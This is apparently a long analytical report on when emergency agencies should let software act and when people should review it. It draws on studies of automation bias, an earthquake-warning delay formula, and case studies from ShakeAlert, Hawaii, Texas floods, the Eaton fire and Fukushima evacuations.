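The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working alone judged 82.7% of the full set correctly, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy overall. A tool that helps new call handlers might therefore make them less accurate a year later, and an agency that tested it only when they were new wouldn't find out.

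### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images.

Estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points with the AI and 14 without it. The researchers also looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one genetic test needs. But by this measure, following the AI's contrary advice did slightly more harm than good. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29, good advice corrected the expert's first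 answer.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But some of the 38 switches may have happened without the AI. People may judge the same image differently after two weeks, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

These switches were no more common with the ten-second limit (19) than without it (19). But the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. The researchers didn't test whether this difference was due to chance, because there were so few cases. If cordons followed the same pattern, officers in a hurry would make bigger mistakes when drawing them, but not more mistakes.

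There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the experts moved each answer towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit (p = .017). More experienced people relied on the AI slightly less.

A longer deadline can have a similar effect. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated what fraction of the steps each programmer would have needed without AI was saved by the tools. This fraction averaged 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = .018). Programmers with less time reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less.

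The score measures how much work people handed over to the AI, not how many errors they missed. But programmers who handed over more generally understood their finished code less well. A few handed over a lot and still understood it, apparently because they used the AI to learn.

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with opposite results. Someone in a hurry may accept advice because checking it takes too long, or ignore it because even reading it takes too long. Which happens may depend on how the advice appears on the screen and what else the person has to do.

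### How people decide what to check

People can't check everything an AI does, so they choose what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how they decide. They checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. They also checked less after the AI had succeeded several times in a row. Some chose to skip checks, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

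This is often a sensible way to use limited attention. A duty officer should check a public warning more carefully than a summary of yesterday's meeting. But emergencies usually combine high stakes with little time, and the interviews don't show which has more effect on how carefully people check. A long record of good advice is also a poor guide when conditions change, because this distribution shift can make a reliable system fail without any visible sign.

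The researchers then tested 36 programmers, who each used an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They usually didn't know when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers tried to check the agent's work beyond the compulsory test. But in 23 cases the extra check was too general to help, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, programmers ran a test that produced evidence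 of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

An officer who reviews an evacuation map might confirm that the street names are right and that the population figures add up, but neither check would reveal that the software had used an old wind reading. To find that error, she would have to ask a crew at the scene which way the wind is blowing.

Visible failures seemed to make the programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task on which the agent had obviously failed. When one successful task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

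Programming skill was a better predictor of who fixed the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that catching errors depends more on knowing the work than on knowing the tool.

### Bainbridge's argument

If people catch errors because they know the work, automation can gradually make them less able to supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Machines take over the routine work, and people are left to monitor them and step in when they fail, often on the hardest cases. But people learn to handle hard cases by doing routine work, and they now do less of it.

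*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and describes two separate losses. People lose skill, and they lose situation awareness, which is a clear picture of what is going on.

Suppose software has assigned ambulances for eleven months and fails during a storm. The dispatcher has to take over by hand. She is out of practice, so each assignment takes her longer. She also doesn't know which crews are free or why the software moved two of them across town. More practice would have kept up her skill, but she would still need several minutes during the storm to find out where the crews are.

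New staff may never acquire the skill. The fire officers Klein and colleagues interviewed recognised trouble by comparing it with fires they had seen. If software takes over the ordinary calls, new call handlers hear fewer of them and have less chance to learn what an ordinary call sounds like, which they need to know to notice a strange one.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The better the system, the longer they go without finding an error. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000 and an officer reviews 20 recommendations a day, she will see a wrong one about every 50 days, and she is unlikely to read the thousandth recommendation as carefully as the first.

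This is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites on AI agents is early or comes from users' own reports. It can't show how quickly a dispatcher would lose her skills. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when software takes over work that people used to do, such as assigning ambulances. It matters less when the software does something nobody did before, such as reading a hundred thousand social media posts, because there was no skill to lose.

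### How far the results carry over to a commander

None of these experiments tested an incident commander. The Copenhagen trial comes closest because its trained staff were handling real emergencies. Their main problem was that correct alerts changed little. In most of the other studies, people did computer tasks that put nobody in danger. The results still help us judge which conditions make errors harder to catch, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to a fire or a gas leak.

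Training and experience should help a commander. More experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI, and better programmers found more defects. Commanders may therefore follow bad advice about a familiar kind of incident less often than the online raters did. But experience does not fully protect people from bad advice. Most of the pathology staff had worked for more than 15 years, and wrong advice still seems to have changed some of their correct answers.

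A commander at the scene can also compare the advice with what she sees and feels. An officer in the emergency operations centre may have only the software's output, so the office and laboratory results probably apply better to the officer than to the commander.

In other ways, a real incident is harder than the experiments. The pathology staff had judged each image themselves two weeks before they saw the AI's estimate, though they may have forgotten their first view, whereas a commander may see the software's suggestion before she has formed any view. She also has to listen to the radio, keep track of her crews and worry about their safety, and a ten-second countdown in a quiet room doesn't reproduce those demands.

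Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a working emergency system. A third of the programming tasks contained a hidden defect, and the pathology AI was substantially wrong on about half the images. Participants who noticed these errors were often reminded that the AI could fail. An officer who has seen months of good advice has less reason to look for mistakes, so the experiments may overstate how many she would catch.

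CBRN incidents combine most of these difficulties. In the chlorine leak, the software's map may be the first estimate the commander sees, and she has little of her own to compare it with. She can still check whether the wind on the map matches the wind at the scene, which requires no knowledge of chemistry. But she has to know that the map depends on the wind reading and have a minute to check it.

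## When is waiting for a person worse than letting the machine act?

Waiting for a person is worse when the delay does more harm than the person prevents by stopping false alarms. An earthquake warning loses its value within seconds, so nobody can usefully check it first. Delaying an evacuation order by ten minutes often does little harm, and a wrong order can hurt people. For the many decisions between these two, a formula can show whether waiting is worse.

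### The delay formula

Suppose software raises an alarm and proposes an action. The agency can let the software act at once, or it can have a person review the alarm and act only if that person agrees. Review is better when

(1 − *h*) × *r* × *F* > *h* × [*B*(0) − (1 − *m*) × *B*(*t*)]

where

- *h* is the chance that the alarm is true
- *B*(0) is the benefit of acting at once on a true alarm
- *B*(*t*) is the benefit of acting on it after a review lasting *t*
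- *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm
- *r* is the share of false alarms that the reviewer stops
- *m* is the share of true alarms that the reviewer wrongly stops.

The left side is what the review saves. The alarm is false with probability 1 − *h*, the reviewer stops a share *r* of false alarms, and each one stopped saves *F*. The right side is the benefit lost to review. Immediate action on a true alarm brings *B*(0). After a review, the agency gets only *B*(*t*), or nothing if the reviewer stops the alarm.

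Two of these inputs are easy to get wrong. The delay *t* runs from the alarm to the action, so it includes the time it takes to wake the duty officer. And *h* depends on both the detector and how rare the hazard is, so it can be as low as 0.1% even for a good chemical sensor. The formula leaves out the staff time that review takes and assumes that nobody reconsiders a true alarm once the reviewer has stopped it.

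### Two cases

Both cases use invented numbers, which measure benefits and losses in points. Acting at once on a true alarm is worth 100 points.

The first alarm is an earthquake warning that tells people to take cover. Let *h* = 0.95, *F* = 10 and *r* = 0.8. The shaking arrives before anyone can finish a review, so *B*(*t*) = 0 and *m* makes no difference. Review saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 points and loses 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the machine should act.

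The other example is an order to evacuate a district near a wildfire. Let *h* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.05. After a ten-minute review, *B*(*t*) = 95. Let *F* = 60, because a needless evacuation endangers frail people and fills the roads. Review saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24 points and loses 0.5 × (100 − 0.95 × 95), or about 4.9, so a person should check first.

The table shows how far each input would have to move to reverse the result if the others stayed the same.

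| Input | Earthquake warning: review becomes better if | Evacuation order: acting at once becomes better if |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | it falls from 0.95 to below 0.07 | it rises from 0.5 to above 0.83 |
| *B*(*t*) | it rises from 0 to above 99.5 | it falls from 95 to below 55 |
| *F* | it rises from 10 to above 2,375 | it falls from 60 to below 12 |
| *r* | no value is high enough | it falls from 0.8 to below 0.16 |
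| *m* | no value makes a difference | it rises from 0.05 to above 0.45 |

The earthquake result is very hard to reverse. Even if the detector were poor, human review would not help, because the warning would arrive after the shaking. The alternative to an automatic warning is no warning. With the losses assumed here, a warning is worth sending whenever *h* is above 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%.

The evacuation result depends mostly on how fast the benefit falls. If it falls by 5 points every ten minutes, a review of up to about 90 minutes is worthwhile. But if the fire is about to cross the only road out, the benefit might drop to 20 points in ten minutes, and the order should go out at once.

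A reviewer who stops 80% of false alarms is probably better than most. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of hidden defects. If the reviewer stopped only 39% of false alarms, the evacuation review would still gain 11.7 points and lose 4.9.

### How earthquake early warning works

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for the West Coast, sends alerts without a person approving them. It detects an earthquake's first, weaker waves (P-waves), which the USGS says travel almost twice as fast as the damaging S-waves and surface waves. Algorithms use these to estimate the earthquake's location, its magnitude and how strongly the ground will shake in each area. If the estimates meet preset criteria, the USGS automatically sends a message to partners who alert the public, according to the Southern California Seismic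 Network. The same message can also slow trains. People get a few seconds' warning, or tens of seconds if they are far enough from the earthquake.

On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. The first alert went out 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, according to a summary from ShakeAlert (2026). S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they reach a town 35 kilometres away in about ten seconds. That leaves people there four or five seconds to receive the alert and get under a table. If a duty officer had taken ten seconds to read and approve the alert, it would have reached them too late, after the S-waves arrived.

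Delivering an earthquake warning can by itself use up the time available before shaking starts. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* reports that warnings sent through federal emergency channels often did not arrive before intense shaking. Many were delayed by more than five seconds, and technical faults stopped others altogether. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Early Warning* notes that people directly above an earthquake may get no warning in any case, because the shaking reaches them and the first instruments at about the same time.

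Places far from the epicentre have more time before the shaking arrives, but the shaking is usually weaker. The Willits alert reached phones around Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles (290 kilometres) away. The S-waves took over a minute to get there, so someone could have checked whether Reno needed a warning. Reno received the alert because ShakeAlert had overestimated the earthquake. The estimate began at magnitude 5.7, peaked at 6.1 after about 17 seconds and ended at 5.8. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered because the system had drawn the boundary too tightly.

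People still make a decision in such a system, but in advance, when they set the threshold for an alert. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) describes this choice for a network of phones that detect shaking. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the network then misses more earthquakes and takes longer to detect the rest. The researchers prioritized limiting false alarms, for example to one a year, because too many could lead people to leave the network.

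The best threshold also depends on what the recipient does with the alert. *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) compares the cost of the damage with the cost of the action that would avoid it. When pupils get under their desks or a train slows down, the action costs far less than the damage it would avoid. But shutting down a nuclear power plant may cost more than the damage that uncertain shaking is likely to do.

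If the action would prevent all the damage, it is worth taking when *h*, the chance that the alarm is true, is greater than the cost of the action divided by the cost of the damage. When the damage would cost ten times as much as the action, an alarm with more than a 10% chance of being true justifies acting. When the action costs more than the damage, even a certain alarm doesn't justify it. The same automatic message can therefore justify stopping a train but not shutting down a reactor.

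### The false alert of December 2025

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles away.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what caused the false alert. The software misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as an earthquake. Three of the stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. The seismometer at a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals did not prevent the alert.

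The Washington Times (2025) reported that this alert was the first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019. If a seismologist had spent a minute reviewing the data before each alert, they might have prevented the false alarm, but they would have delayed about 170 warnings of real earthquakes, most of them until it was too late to take cover.

Better software is a more promising remedy. Three of the five stations shared a communications fault, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A program can check in a fraction of a second whether agreeing stations depend on the same connection. Waiting for more stations would also cut false alarms but use up some of the warning time.

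Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the first "through and through false alert" caused by something in the field. Earlier errors had sent alerts about real earthquakes to too many people. His description leaves out a mistake in October 2023, when a drill planned for 10:19 a.m. set off phones at 3:19 a.m. The USGS blamed a time zone mix-up, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). Human error is still possible without an approval step, because people set up the system.

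In March 2026, the automated detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8, but these reports did not set off loud alarms on phones. If false alerts became frequent, people might switch alerts off, which would make every later warning less useful. *F* should include that loss, but in the invented case *F* would have to rise more than two hundredfold before review made sense.

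### Hawaii's false missile alert

An approval step can fail too. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent a statewide alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the channels that had carried the alert.

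The employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real because he had not heard or had not understood that the exercise was a test, according to a finding quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* reports that the agency held the drill during a change of shift and that the day supervisor was in the wrong place. The agency also had no plan for correcting a false alarm.

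More automation in sending the alert would not have helped, because the software did what the employee told it to do. A check against missile-tracking data might have helped, since there was no missile to track. But a system that sent alerts automatically from those data would produce its own false alarms.

Automation would have helped most with the correction. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on behalf of the FCC that officials realised the mistake very quickly. If the software had contained a ready-made cancellation message, they might have sent it within a minute or two.

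The agency responded by requiring two people to approve every test and live alert. This should stop more false alarms, and if the second person takes 15 seconds, a real missile warning is delayed only slightly. However, two people who hear the same unclear drill message can both misunderstand it. The second approval is more useful if that person checks something else, such as whether the military has reported a launch.

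### The Texas floods

On 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas. The timeline below comes mainly from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The time of the county's own alert comes from city records in the Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025). Hunt is a small town on the river, and Kerrville is about 9.5 miles (15 km) downstream.

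| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The weather service sends a flash flood warning to phones in parts of the county, including Hunt |
| about 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:33 | The weather service issues a river flood warning for Kerrville, which does not go to phones |
| 3:39–3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency management coordinator and the sheriff's office, and get no answer |
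| 4:03 | The weather service sends a flash flood emergency for the Hunt area to phones |
| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
| 5:02 | The county sends an alert about Hunt through its own system, CodeRED |
| 5:10 | The river peaks at Hunt at 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) |
| 5:34 | The weather service sends phones a flash flood emergency that covers the river down to Kerrville |
| about 6:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
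| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the coordinator |

The first warning came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt, well above the weather service's 65-minute target, so human approval did not make it late. But it came in the middle of the night, and its wording may not have stood out. The lowest level of flash flood warning doesn't go to phones, so the local forecast office had decided to label all its flash flood warnings "considerable" or "catastrophic". As a result, people could not tell from a "considerable" warning whether this flood was worse than usual.

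Automation would probably have helped Kerrville. Its first phone alert came at 5:34, only 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage. Forecasters had issued the river flood warning two hours earlier, but the alert system isn't set up to send such warnings to phones. If it had been, people in Kerrville would have had 147 minutes. Some might still have stayed, because the warning was for only moderate flooding, which threatens the lowest homes. But sending every such warning to phones would also wake many people for minor floods.

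Kerr County's alert is the clearest case of waiting for a person. Officials confirmed a 40-minute lag in sending mass warnings, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025), while Good Morning America reported a 90-minute wait. A state legislator said dispatchers were overwhelmed with phone calls and radio traffic. If so, most of *t* in the formula was time spent waiting for somebody to be free to act, and very little was spent checking whether the flood was real.

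Software could have passed the 4:03 emergency on to CodeRED immediately, 59 minutes before the county sent its own alert. The benefit is uncertain because people usually have to sign up for CodeRED, and many who had signed up may already have received the federal alert.

There were no river gauges upstream of Hunt on the South Fork, where the summer camp Camp Mystic stands, so no software could have used river readings from there. Nobody in the county was answering the phone either, so forecasters relied on radar and rain gauges to issue the 4:03 emergency. The last step from a warning to a rescue can also fail. Counsellors at the camp could not contact its owners during the flood, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

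Texas has since required sirens in areas that the floods hit and that have flooded before. Sirens can wake people who have no phone beside them, and software could sound the sirens without waiting for the county. But the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that two bills to address the lack of training requirements for local coordinators failed, so counties and cities can still hire coordinators with no formal training.

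Gustavo Scotti di Uccio, who runs a security firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues in *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies* that flash floods and wildfires escalate too fast for people to assess by hand, and that the bottleneck is always in gathering and interpreting data. The missing gauges partly support this, but Hunt had 106 minutes to respond, and Kerrville's forecast existed more than two hours before the flood. The delays there came from alert settings and unanswered phones.

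### The Eaton fire

On the night of 7 January 2025, the Eaton fire burned into Altadena, near Los Angeles. All but one of the 19 people it killed died west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist. The evacuation order for that area came at 3:25 the next morning.

Reviewers disagree about whether the order was late. The Los Angeles County Fire Department commissioned an investigation from the consultancy Citygate and summarised the result in *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). Citygate concluded that the existing orders were adequate until 2:18 and that the joint command then started on new ones immediately. By its account, the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13, which gave residents an hour and 48 minutes to leave.

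Castleman, Ellis and Toohey drew on an earlier county review in the Los Angeles Times to describe a failure to issue timely evacuation orders. An Associated Press analysis, carried in WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*, found that orders for some neighbourhoods came long after houses had burned. The accounts may be partly compatible, because wind can carry embers far ahead of the main fire and ignite houses. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

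Even on Citygate's timeline, the order came 67 minutes after 2:18. The consultancy that wrote the earlier review had found that each notification took 20 to 30 minutes to send, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. If sending took 25 of the 67 minutes, software that sent orders instantly would have brought this one forward to about 3:00. Some of the remaining delay may have been organisational. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found that county policies contradicted one another about who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders, a conflict that software can't settle during a fire.

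It is much less clear that software should have made the decision. Wind grounded aircraft after the first 30 minutes, so neither the commanders nor a fire-spread model had current data on the fire's edge. A model using old positions might have missed western Altadena too. A simpler rule might have worked better, such as ordering everyone downwind to leave when the wind passes a set speed and aircraft can't fly. But that rule would sometimes have sent thousands of people onto dark roads in hurricane-force winds unnecessarily.

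With the aircraft grounded, there was also less reason to wait for review. A reviewer stops false alarms by using information that the machine doesn't have, and that night the commanders had little of it. If waiting brings no new information, *r* hardly rises while *B*(*t*) keeps falling. The best investment may therefore be a better view of the fire, and the fire department is now testing satellite images to track fires and embers when aircraft can't fly.

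Accounts also differ on when the delay began. Field staff recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the command evacuate the Altadena foothills, which would make the wait more than three hours. The command did not recall this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the original review, reports that text messages from that time mention only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. The messages don't confirm the suggestion. Software that logged each request and reply would have shown the command which requests were still unanswered, and would have shown investigators when the delay began.

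### Ninety seconds in the United Arab Emirates

People can sometimes make the decision even when the deadline is short. At a panel in May 2026, Saif Al Dhaheri, director of the United Arab Emirates' National Operations Center, said response teams often had only 90 seconds to act during missile and drone threats. The Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026) reports that technology supported the process but people made the decisions. Al Dhaheri would let software handle low-level responses, such as those to routine power or communication outages.

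Whether a person can decide in time depends on how fast the hazard moves and how long it takes to reach someone who is ready to decide. The teams in Al Dhaheri's account had only 90 seconds, but they were already watching the systems. If someone at a screen can decide in 20 seconds, most of that window is still left to act. The Texas officials had far more time, but forecasters in Kerr County first had to find somebody who would answer the phone.

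Operators may also have the same 90 seconds for two different actions, sounding a siren so that people take shelter and launching an interceptor. A false siren takes a few minutes of people's time and causes some fear, while an interceptor can drop wreckage on a neighbourhood. The panel heard of operators who had to delay an interception because civilians were below.

Suppose that *h* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, and that a 20-second review reduces the benefit from 100 points to 90. These numbers are again invented. For either action, review reduces the expected benefit by 0.8 × (100 − 0.95 × 90) = 11.6 points. If firing at a false target does 200 points of harm, review prevents an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 20 points of harm, so a person should decide. If a false siren does 5 points of harm, review prevents only 0.5 points, so the siren should sound automatically while the operators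 are still deciding whether to fire.

Al Dhaheri's account shows that people can make the decision themselves within 90 seconds, but it doesn't show that they decide better than software would. He gave no figures for how often operators overruled the system or how often they were right to do so.

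## Which decisions should stay with people even if the machine is accurate?

SAPEA advises crisis managers not to refer morally challenging decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool. Most of its reasons would still apply if the tool made no factual errors and could choose evacuation routes or sort casualties better than people do. The values involved are abstract and hard to express in a form that a machine can use. AI also can't take part in the democratic debate through which societies settle conflicts between values, and SAPEA questions whether it has a mandate to make such decisions.

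### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Engineers define the conditions in which a system can work, such as daylight and low wind for a search drone. SAPEA recommends also setting moral limits on what the system does, which it calls a moral operational design domain. A system should operate only within both the technical conditions and the moral limits.

Software could rank flood victims by how many years they have left to live and send the boats to the youngest first. This is technically simple, but an agency may decide that its software should never do it, and better technology would not resolve that objection. By contrast, a warning system ought to reach people who have no phone but may have no way to do so, which is a problem better technology can solve.

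SAPEA is less clear about whether AI should advise. It accepts that AI can help collect information and analyse risks, but doubts that AI has a mandate even to support high-impact decisions. Taken strictly, this would stop software from calculating how many care-home residents might die on a long bus journey, which an official needs to know before she orders the buses. A more defensible position is that software may estimate the consequences, while people decide how much each one counts. Four arguments support this position, but they don't all justify the same amount of human involvement.

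### Some choices set one group against another

1. Some emergency decisions make one group safer at another group's expense.
2. Facts alone can't settle how much one group's loss should count against the other's gain, so any decision gives weights to the two groups.
3. The people affected should have a say in those weights, directly or through representatives.
4. Software can't represent them or argue on their behalf.
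5. Therefore people should choose the weights.

Even a perfect radiation map could have shown rescuers at Fukushima only how much danger they faced, not how much they should accept to save someone. In infoLibre's *Quince años después de Fukushima* (2026), Tomoko Kobayashi, who runs an inn about 30 kilometres from the plant, described meeting a man whose cousin had died trapped in water and rubble after the tsunami. People outside the contaminated zone could hear the cousin shouting, but nobody could rescue him because he was inside it. Her account of the death is second-hand.

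A council could debate the weights in a piece of software and vote on them months before an emergency. A commander at the edge of the zone can't hold a public debate, and nobody can examine the weights in her head. This is a good reason not to make people weigh every case afresh, but the decision would still stay with people, because the council members would set the weights. The case for judgement at the scene is that a council won't think of everyone. It might agree on weights for patients and rescuers, for example, and forget the night staff of a care home.

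### Someone has to answer for the decision

1. An agency owes the people it harms an explanation, and a remedy if it was wrong.
2. Only someone who can give reasons and bear consequences can provide these.
3. Software can't testify at an inquiry, resign or pay damages.
4. Therefore a person has to make the decision.

Someone can be accountable for a decision without making it. A fire chief answers for crews she doesn't personally direct, and she could answer for software in the same way. Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable, either. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned a ruling that four former executives of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, should pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident. The court found that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami, according to Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima’s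 Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Evacuees also sued TEPCO and the government. High courts ordered TEPCO to pay damages but found the government not liable, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals.

A better version of the argument is about control. It is fair to hold the fire chief responsible for her crews because she trained them, can ask them why they went in and can change how they work. If she uses software whose workings the vendor keeps secret, she may not be able to do any of this. So a person needs enough control over the decision to be fairly held responsible for it, whether or not she makes it herself.

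### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for something they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents and their media coverage. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone shields the technology instead, and the person operating it bears the cost. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

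The duty officer asked to approve a map with four shaded streets could easily end up in this position. Suppose she approves it, the gas reaches a fifth street and people die there. The log shows her name and the time she approved the map, but not who chose to use wind readings from a distant airport or who decided that one officer should cover the whole county at night. Investigators who start from the log will look at her first. If the agency only dismisses her, the next officer's map will still use wind readings from the same airport.

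In an abstract published by the University of Miami School of Law, Elish describes keeping a human in the loop as an assurance that human judgement can always overrule automation. She argues that in practice, shared control complicates the question of who is accountable. An approval step can therefore make an agency look more accountable while making it harder to find out who caused an error.

The idea can also excuse people who deserve blame. If a crew had radioed that the fifth street smelled of bleach, and the officer had ignored the message despite having five minutes to act on it, she should answer for that because she had real control. To judge her fairly, investigators would have to establish what she knew, how long she had and what else she could have done. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but they are a small number of famous accidents and don't establish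 how often this happens.

### Force needs a legitimate authority

1. A compulsory evacuation or quarantine overrides people's own choices.
2. Only a body with a recognised right to use force may do this, and only within limits.
3. Software has no such right.
4. Therefore the order has to come from people who do.

At a symposium in 2024, the Japanese bioethicist Kaori Muto said that measures restricting individual rights are permissible only if they are demonstrably effective and limited in time (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026, *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*).

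However, machines already use a kind of force. A level crossing barrier stops drivers without a police officer present. People don't think the barrier itself needs authority, because a public body authorised the rule it applies. A public body could likewise authorise a rule for issuing automatic evacuation orders.

But the barrier rises again after a few minutes, and hardly anyone has a good reason to drive through it. A woman who has to leave home, however, may have a father who depends on a ventilator and can't travel by bus, so she needs to reach someone who can listen and make an exception. Someone also has to keep checking that the measure still works, which people don't always do well. Muto reported that some Japanese hospitals and care homes kept strict limits on visitors after the government lifted its COVID-19 measures in April 2022, which made life worse for older people. Software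 with a built-in expiry date would have ended those limits on time. The argument therefore allows automatic limits on officials as well as human control over software.

### People follow those they trust

People are more likely to take protective action if they trust whoever advises it, and they trust people they know more than they trust software. If this is true, a person should give the order. SAPEA similarly says that cooperation between European crisis organisations depends on emotional intelligence, cultural sensitivity and diplomatic skills that AI can't replicate.

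Having a trusted fire chief read out an order that software chose gets around this argument only if she understands the decision. She doesn't have to make it herself, but if a resident asks why his street is on the list and she can't explain, he will have less reason to believe her next time.

This is the weakest of the four arguments because it depends on attitudes that can change. If residents came to trust the software more than their mayor, the same reasoning would support letting the software give the order.

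### Evacuation deaths at Fukushima

Evacuation after a nuclear accident is a hard test for these arguments, because moving frail patients can kill more of them than the radiation would. Matsumoto and colleagues report that when three hospitals near the Fukushima plant evacuated, 43 patients died immediately afterwards and 17 more died within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes such deaths to the interruption of medical care. Staff hurried patients out by bus, and some died of kidney failure or hypothermia without receiving an excessive radiation dose.

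In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) compared the risks of evacuation and radiation for 191 residents and 184 staff at three nursing homes in Minamisoma. The homes were 20 to 30 kilometres from the plant, where the government had told people to stay indoors, but all three evacuated within two weeks. The study's estimates, adjusted for age, sex and care needs, imply that about 21% of the residents died within 90 days, compared with about 9% in homes in nearby Soma that did not evacuate.

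The researchers used days of life lost to compare residents' early deaths with cancers that might kill staff decades later. They considered the actual evacuation, a later one, and two cases in which everyone stayed and received a fixed dose in the first year. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and international reference levels for emergencies range from 20 to 100 mSv.

| What the homes do | Days lost by residents through evacuation | Days lost by residents through radiation | Days lost by staff through radiation |
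|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on 22 March, as assumed from actual events | 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Leave on 20 June | unknown | 1.7 | 26 |
| Stay and receive 20 mSv | none | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stay and receive 100 mSv | none | 530 | 5,300 |

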